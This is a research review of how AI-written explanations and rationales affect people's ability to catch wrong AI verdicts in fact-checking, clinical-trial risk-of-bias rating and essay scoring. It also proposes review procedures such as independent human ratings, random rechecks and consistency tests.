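In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with source passages as aids to fact-checking. Their 80 participants, 16 per group, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose contributors had tried to fool other people. One group had no help, another read ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and another read an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, "true" or "false". The model had the same paragraphs, and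 78% of its verdicts were right.

| | No help | Ten paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when the model's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when the model's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People given explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for people given passages, and were just as accurate overall. But when the model was wrong, they were less accurate than people with no help, and less accurate than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that some needed more care. Several said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

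People who read the model's explanations agreed with 87% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.34. The group given source paragraphs never saw the verdicts, but its judgments matched 79% of the correct ones and 46% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.72. A colleague's agreement with an AI verdict is better evidence if the colleague has access to the source than if they have read only the AI's explanation.

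Explanations nevertheless produce more correct decisions if the AI is right often enough. In this study the break-even point comes from

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.70. If more than 70% of the model's verdicts are right, people with explanations make fewer mistakes, and if fewer are right, people with paragraphs do. The same calculation gives 75% for explanations against sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and 74% for explanations against retrieved passages in the CSIRO study. The close agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks and samples were quite different, and people might read more critically if they knew that a system was often wrong.

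The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for the fact-checking study rises from 70% to 92%. An organisation that screens trial reports with an AI judge and worries mainly about accepting biased trials would therefore do better with passages than with explanations, unless the judge is very accurate.

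Si and colleagues also gave one group both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the two. This group did no better than the group that had only the paragraphs. Together with the result for sources, this suggests that a persuasive explanation can lead people to give less weight to the evidence next to it.

### Arguments for and against the answer

A rationale can also argue both sides. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain why a claim was true and, separately, why it was false. They showed people both explanations side by side, without the model's verdict. This reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations compared with showing only one side, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than people who read the paragraphs.

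One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it relied on counting proposed missions as actual visits and on treating Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". A reader can reject both points without looking anything up, and the weakness of the argument is then some evidence for the claim.

Some arguments against a right answer are harder to dismiss. Palod and colleagues reproduce a two-sided rationale for a correct solution to an integral. The case against it lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't point to any in the solution. Someone who can't do the calculation may find this list worrying. If such arguments were as convincing against right answers as against wrong ones, two-sided rationales would lead people to reject more of both without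 helping them tell the two apart.

In the study, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often, and right answers 6 points less often, than people who read only an argument for it. In the regression, the difference was significant for wrong answers (p = 0.017) but not for right ones (p = 0.11). Two-sided rationales therefore look better than one-sided ones. The evidence that they expose wrong answers better than a plain answer or a reasoning trace is weaker, since neither of those differences was significant.

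The value of an opposing argument to an AI judge depends largely on whether it contains something specific. A reader of the fictional trial rating has nothing to check if the argument is only that "the dropout figures might have been misread." If the argument is that "three times as many people left the treatment arm as the control arm," the reader can look up both numbers in the report and see whether dropout was balanced.

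### Flawed reasoning and stated confidence

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how people react when the reasoning itself is flawed. Their 68 participants each read six answers to factual questions, half with a sound rationale and half with a flawed one. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one.

The study appears to measure only how often people accept right answers, because the answers came from the dataset and only the rationales contained planted errors. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and both versions give the correct answer, "no". The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion anyway. People who accepted this answer were right to do so, and the 14% who rejected an answer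 with a flawed rationale probably made a mistake. The 86% acceptance rate is therefore probably not a sign of over-reliance. The study didn't measure how a flawed rationale affects acceptance of a wrong answer, so its figures give no likelihood ratio.

The result shows that some people treat a flawed argument as a reason to reject a good answer. Participants described a mismatch between reasoning and answer as confusing, even when the answer seemed right. Many probably knew where Miami is. On a harder question, a flaw in the reasoning might matter more because readers would have less other information for judging the answer.

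In the same experiment, some rationales ended with a sentence expressing strong confidence in the reasoning, some ended with a hesitant sentence, and the rest had neither. Acceptance was 96% with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the hesitant one. Average trust in the information, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75 respectively. The 12-point gap in acceptance between confident and hesitant sentences was larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed rationales.

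Each of these sentences appeared equally often with sound and flawed rationales, so by design they were as uninformative as random citations. Some people saw the rationale at once, some after a short delay, and some only if they pressed a button, but this made no significant difference.

An actual judge's statement of confidence may be worth more if it appears more often with right verdicts than with wrong ones. A developer can measure this on work that qualified people have already graded. In an invented example, "very confident" accompanies 90% of a judge's right verdicts and 75% of its wrong ones, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and deserves little weight. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which language models' stated confidence was often too high, particularly on specialised tasks. They also cite an older study of AI advice in which confidence scores brought people's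 trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Some rationales help people catch mistakes, while others mainly persuade them. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

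Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe people as weighing effort against benefits when they decide how to use an AI's answer. A person can accept the answer without further thought, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. If checking with the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no more reason to check. On this view, many earlier experiments found no drop in over-reliance because their explanations didn't make checking easier.

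A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

C < p × e × L

where C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, e is the chance that the check exposes the mistake, and L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. In the experiment with exam problems, someone who accepted every answer earned an average of 12.5 cents per problem, and someone who judged perfectly earned 25 cents. The most that participants could gain by working through a difficult physics problem was therefore 12.5 cents.

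Several of the results fit this account:

- **Reasoning traces on exam problems.** Following a long derivation takes nearly as much skill as producing it. The account predicts that traces will not help people reject wrong answers, and people accepted 54% of them with or without a trace.
- **Sources.** A link makes it possible to test an answer, and people with links accepted fewer wrong answers. It still costs time. Participants who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question, and most people left the sources closed.
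- **Contradictions.** Comparing 213 million with 430 million takes seconds, and people rejected more of the wrong answers that came with such a contradiction.

In the fact-checking study, explanations cut the time per claim by 60% but did not make the verdict easier to check, because they gave readers no independent evidence to compare it with. Readers saved time largely by skipping the check, so whenever the model was wrong, they made extra mistakes that cancelled out the benefit of deciding faster.

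Traces increased the acceptance of right answers by 15 points, which over-reliance doesn't explain. A confident sentence also changed how many answers people accepted, even though it didn't make them easier to check. Readers may estimate p, the chance of a mistake, from the rationale. Fluent or confident text would then lower their estimate and make checking seem less worthwhile, even though the effort required and the true chance of a mistake stay the same. This would also explain why people with explanations wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions about wrong answers. But an account that includes both the effort of checking and the reader's estimate of p can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the two separately, and none of the experiments with answers and rationales described here did so.

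By this account, a rationale for a quality grade is better when it breaks the grade into facts a reader can look up. If the rationale for the fictional trial gives dropout as 18 of 100 and 6 of 100 and links to the table with these figures, the reader can confirm them in under a minute and spend the rest of the time judging whether the gap matters.

To check an essay grade that rests on "a weak overall argument", the reader has to read the whole essay, and could then grade it without the AI judge. The rationale can still help by naming the paragraph where the argument fails, which lets the reader check that criticism quickly. But the reader still has to read the rest of the essay to see whether it has strengths that outweigh the failure.

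## Review procedures that use rationales

An organisation that uses an AI judge usually has to decide whether to trust a whole set of verdicts. Suppose it has AI ratings for 1,000 trial reports. According to *ROBoto2*, trained reviewers need at least 30 minutes to apply RoB 2 to one report, so rating all 1,000 by hand would take 500 hours or more. If the organisation has only 50 hours, it must choose which verdicts people examine and what they see before they decide.

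### Why approving verdicts one by one becomes rubber-stamping

Many evaluation tools show a person each AI verdict and ask them to approve or correct it. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, warns that this leads to rubber-stamping, in which people approve the AI's labels without examining them critically. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value. Another is workload, because people rely more on the AI's proposal when they are short of time. In a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues, which Dietz cites, people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

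Checking takes effort, and the more accurate the judge, the less often a check exposes a mistake. A reviewer who has just confirmed 50 correct verdicts therefore has little reason to look closely at the next one. Approval records can't show whether reviewers have stopped paying attention, because a perfect judge and an inattentive reviewer both produce 100% approval. The organisation can find out by mixing in some verdicts that it knows are wrong. If reviewers approve 12 of 20 planted mistakes, about 60% of wrong verdicts get past them, and the likelihood ratio of their approval is at most 1 / 0.60, or 1.67.

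Some tools also feed the reviewers' corrections back to the judge as examples. Dietz points out that anchoring then contaminates the feedback meant to correct the judge. If a reviewer approves a mistake, the judge receives it as an example of good grading.

Reviewers sometimes overrule the AI. In the *ROBoto2* project, two medical experts rated 276 trials with draft answers from GPT-3.5. They kept 57.6% of its answers and 71.3% of its rationales. They rated 47 trials as high risk, while the model's answers alone would have put 101 in that category. But these figures don't show how many of the answers they kept were wrong, and the project didn't measure anchoring.

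The published totals imply that raters working without the model called 109 of 245 trials high risk (44%), compared with 17% for the assisted raters. This comparison is rough because the two groups rated different trials, some of the raters were different, and one row in the table of totals adds up to more trials than the dataset contains. The gap may therefore have nothing to do with the model, but it is large enough to justify an experiment that randomly assigns trials to the two methods.

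### Recording a human verdict first

A reviewer can avoid anchoring by rating the trial and writing down the main reason before seeing the AI's output. This takes as long as an ordinary assessment, so the organisation can do it only for a sample of trials. The AI's rationale is useful afterwards, when the two verdicts differ. If the reviewer chose "some concerns" and the AI chose "low risk", the reviewer can quickly see from the 12% in the AI's rationale that it pooled the two arms.

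In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026), three medical students rated nine trials with a simpler tool than RoB 2 and settled their disagreements by 26 May 2025. The researchers ran four language models on the same trials on 30 and 31 May, so the models' output could not have influenced the students. The researchers suggest that a model could act as a third reviewer or point out possible errors, or that people could judge only the complex cases and disagreements.

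The machine-learning conference ICLR tried something similar. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a randomised experiment offered language-model feedback on 20,000 reviews that people had already written. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer. These numbers measure changes in the reviews, not whether the feedback led to better decisions about the papers.

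*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes an analysis that found at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, which raised the probability of acceptance by an estimated 3.1%. *Prestige over merit* cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs that also found AI-assisted reviews more lenient. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out that AI users received better papers. But reviewers who used AI may have been more generous anyway, and their higher scores are not necessarily wrong.

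People can also choose the evidence before they see what the AI chose. Dietz recommends having experts list the information that matters and using a language model to search large amounts of text for it. For the fictional trial, an expert might list how many participants left each arm and why. A program could then flag every rationale that omits either. Dietz is still developing this approach, and the article gives no figures on how well it works.

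For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) gave two legal experts separate tasks. One marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The other judged whether those passages, and passages extracted by two automatic methods, supported the outcome and were sufficient to reach it. The automatically extracted passages differed substantially from the experts' reasons, although they did well on tests of faithfulness to the model. The model was a classifier that writes no explanations, but an organisation could divide the review of an AI judge's quotations in the same way. The person selecting passages should not know the AI's verdict, unlike the expert in this study, who knew that the Court had found a violation.

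### Comparing the judge with expert grades

Another option is to have experts grade a set of work independently and then run the judge on the same work. Several studies have done this for risk of bias. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compares Anthropic's Claude 2 with the ratings in published Cochrane reviews and cites studies of how well human raters agree with one another. The table also includes results listed in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. All the figures are kappas (agreement corrected for chance) for the overall rating.

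| Raters compared | Trials | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 and Cochrane authors | 100 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Cochrane authors | 157 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT-4o and human raters | 100 | 0.24 |
| Follow-up by the same group, trials with newborns | 61 | 0.43 |
| Four people working independently | 70 | 0.16 |
| Four people, before and after writing shared guidance | 16 | −0.15, then 0.42 |

The models agree poorly with people, but people also agree poorly with each other unless they have settled how to apply the criteria. So we can't tell from a low kappa alone whether the problem is the judge or the reference. The models in the table are also several generations old.

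Rationales can help explain why a model and human reviewers disagree. Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors gave opposite ratings, one "low risk" and the other "high risk", in 18 cases across the five domains. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared both justifications with the original trial reports. They sided with the Cochrane authors in six cases and never with Claude. In the other 12, they would have chosen "some concerns", so the published rating also seemed too extreme. The researchers don't report hiding which justification came from the model, and knowing this may have influenced their decisions.

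Claude and the Cochrane authors sometimes reported different percentages of missing data, and in other cases disagreed about how much the missing data mattered. A reader can settle the first kind of disagreement by looking up the number, but settling the second requires a shared rule about how much missing data is acceptable.

The rationale can also show which standard a judge applied. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human raters scored one-sentence interpretations of interview remarks. One speaker had said "oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation described the speaker as astonished. People gave it 4.89 out of 5 on average, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". The explanation shows that the judge penalised any inference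 beyond the speaker's literal words, even though the task was to make such inferences. A developer could then correct the instructions.

The comparison should include the spread of grades as well as the average. *Prestige over merit* reports that scores in reviews written entirely by language models were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. A judge that gives nearly every paper the same score can have the right average and still be useless for choosing between papers.

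### Right quotation, wrong rating

An organisation might save time by checking only whether the judge found the right evidence. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* tested how informative that check would be. Ten models rated risk of bias in 1,048 cases from 659 trials and supplied supporting text. The researchers compared that text with the sentences experts had quoted for their own ratings under an older version of Cochrane's tool. They counted evidence as right if its Jaccard similarity to the experts' evidence (the amount of text the two passages share, divided by the total amount in either) was at least 0.8.

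Even with the right evidence, the models' rating error rates ranged from 18.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 40.1% (Baichuan M2, a medical model). A reviewer who confirmed that a quotation was the one an expert would have chosen could therefore be at most about 81% confident in the rating. In an additional test, one model that saw only the sentences the experts had quoted was 61.4% accurate, about 3 percentage points lower than when it saw more of the surrounding text. This was a single run, but it suggests that even the experts' quotations may leave out context that the rating depends on.

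The study also reports that 31.6% to 48.3% of all predictions were "blind guesses", meaning correct ratings without the right evidence. That label is too strong, because it can include ratings backed by much of the right evidence. If an expert quoted 20 words and the model quoted the same 20 plus 10 more, the similarity would be 20 / 30, or 0.67, and a correct rating would count as a guess. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses was 46.5% with a similarity threshold of 0.9 but 3.1% with a threshold of 0.1. Most of its blind guesses at 0.9 therefore came with text that overlapped at least slightly with the experts' evidence.

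Grading the reasoning as well as the answer is one way to avoid crediting lucky answers. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, which had models assess studies of medical tests, counted an assessment as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this standard, the models were right 67% to 77% of the time.

### Similar reasons in essay scoring

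Another possible shortcut is to check whether the judge's reasons resemble an expert's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) covers 30 emails written in Chinese by American college students. Seven models and two certified raters scored each email from 0 to 6. Software measured how similar each model's rationale was to the first rater's, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The table gives score agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Agreement between the two human raters was 0.87.

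| Model | Score agreement with the first rater | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one essay) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

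Hua and colleagues conclude that a model's reasons were consistently more similar to the rater's when the two scores matched. But in their figures, six of the seven models gave more similar reasons when the scores differed by one point, though some of the differences are tiny. Among matching scores, OpenAI's o1 gave the reasons most similar to the rater's, yet four other models agreed better with the rater's scores. GPT-4o had the best score agreement, but its reasons were no more similar to the rater's than those of Gemini 1.5, which had the worst.

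Most of the figures in the last column are based on only 10 to 14 essays. The measure is also crude. Software of this kind may rate "the ideas are well connected" and "the ideas are poorly connected" as similar because they use nearly the same words. The researchers also deleted all Chinese characters from the rationales, including any quotations from the emails, so the comparison left out much of the evidence. Until a better measure shows otherwise, an organisation shouldn't treat a resemblance to expert reasoning as a sign that the grade is right.

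### Random rechecks and the 3/n rule

Experts can also recheck a random sample of the judge's actual verdicts against the source. If a share p of all verdicts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all right is

(1 − p)^n

If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the chance of 60 clean checks is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. An organisation that finds no mistakes in 60 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The general limit comes from setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

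p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The hours in the table assume 30 minutes per check.

| Random checks, all clean | Error rate is below about | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 |
| 60 | 5% | 30 |
| 100 | 3% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 150 |

The total number of verdicts hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty checks that find no errors support the same claim about 1,000 verdicts as about 100,000.

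The rule is demanding, since a judge that is wrong only 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing 60 checks without a mistake. If reviewers find one mistake in 60, they can claim only that the error rate is below about 8%. An organisation that wants to allow for one mistake and still claim "below 5%" needs 93 checks. It should choose that number in advance, because adding checks until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

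The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake in the sample. If they catch only a share s, the limit becomes about 3/(ns). In the CSIRO study of tables about threatened animals, people caught about 74% of wrong answers with the full document and 40% with only the model's explanation. At those rates, 60 checks with no mistakes found would support an error rate below 7% with the document and below 12% with only the explanation. Reviewers should therefore work from the trial report and record their own rating before they read the rationale.

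Experts often disagree about risk of bias, so even an excellent judge would rarely match a reviewer 60 times in a row. The organisation therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a mistake. For example, it could show both ratings to another expert, without saying which is the AI's, and count the AI's rating as wrong only if the expert finds no reasonable case for it in the report.

The limit applies only to the kind of verdicts in the sample. In 16 of the 18 opposite ratings in the Claude 2 study, the model chose "low risk" and the Cochrane authors chose "high risk". An organisation that worries about missing biased trials should therefore draw its sample from the "low risk" verdicts alone. It also needs a new sample whenever the model or prompt changes.

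When a recheck finds a mistake, rationales can help the organisation find similar ones. If the judge got a rating wrong because it pooled dropout from the two arms, the organisation can search all the other rationales for any that use a single overall dropout figure and review those verdicts too.

### Why unconvincing rationales are the wrong sample

Rechecking only the verdicts whose rationales look weak can miss most of the errors. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, and 920 had rationales that sounded convincing. Of the other 80 verdicts, 40 were wrong. Rechecking those 80 would expose 40 mistakes but leave 160 among the unchecked 920, an error rate of 17%.

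The 80 checks can't show how many of the other 920 verdicts are wrong. Even if all 80 verdicts had been right, the 3/n rule would not apply, because verdicts with convincing rationales had no chance of being chosen. Nor does the rule apply to any other hand-picked sample. Han and colleagues had people rate 60 interpretations, the same number as in the "below 5%" calculation, but chose them deliberately to cover different speakers, lengths and models. That is a sensible way to find different kinds of disagreement, but it can't support the 5% limit.

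Targeted checks are still efficient at finding mistakes. In the example, half of the unconvincing verdicts were wrong, compared with a fifth of all verdicts. An organisation can use both methods if it keeps the results separate, using the random sample to estimate the error rate and the targeted checks to correct individual verdicts.

### Running the judge again

Repeat runs are much faster than human checks. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues had Claude 2 rate 100 trials three times each in about two hours, or 24 seconds per assessment. An organisation can rerun the judge with author labels removed, or with the order of two answers swapped, and compare how many verdicts change with how many change when the original prompt is repeated. The rationales from these runs can show whether the judge also cites different evidence. These tests are still needed when the judge's notes are locked before scoring,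 as in Proof-Before-Preference.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Even at its lowest randomness setting, Claude 2 gave the same ratings in all three runs for 68 trials and different ones for 32. Its agreement with the Cochrane authors was similar for both groups of trials. Repeating the runs therefore showed that some ratings were unstable but did not identify the ones people would dispute.

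### When the rationale and the verdict disagree

A rationale that contradicts its verdict is a good reason for extra review. For RoB 2, a program can find such cases by applying Cochrane's flowchart to the model's answers and comparing the result with the model's rating. For example, the model might answer that many participants' outcomes are missing, that no evidence shows the result is free of bias, and that people probably left because of how the treatment was going. The flowchart then gives "high risk", so a "low risk" rating would contradict those answers.

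*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* applied this test to 626 assessments by each model. For missing data, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating matched its own answers 88% of the time, compared with 19% for Llama 4 Maverick. A stricter test required every answer, domain rating and overall rating in an assessment to fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it 45% of the time, the best result of the ten models, and Llama 3.3 70B never passed.

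If an organisation had people rate every trial whose assessment failed the complete test, they would have to rate about 550 of its 1,000 trials even with the best of these models, which would take 275 hours. The organisation can reduce this number by letting the flowchart compute the ratings. The study reports that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. People can then concentrate on whether the answers are true, which the flowchart can't check.

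Other contradictions can also trigger a review, such as generated code that returns a different number when rerun, or an opposing argument that cites a specific fact from the report. But most wrong verdicts may not trigger one, because their rationales usually support them, as they did in the PRIMEAPE study. An organisation that reviews contradictions therefore also needs to review a random sample of the assessments that look consistent.
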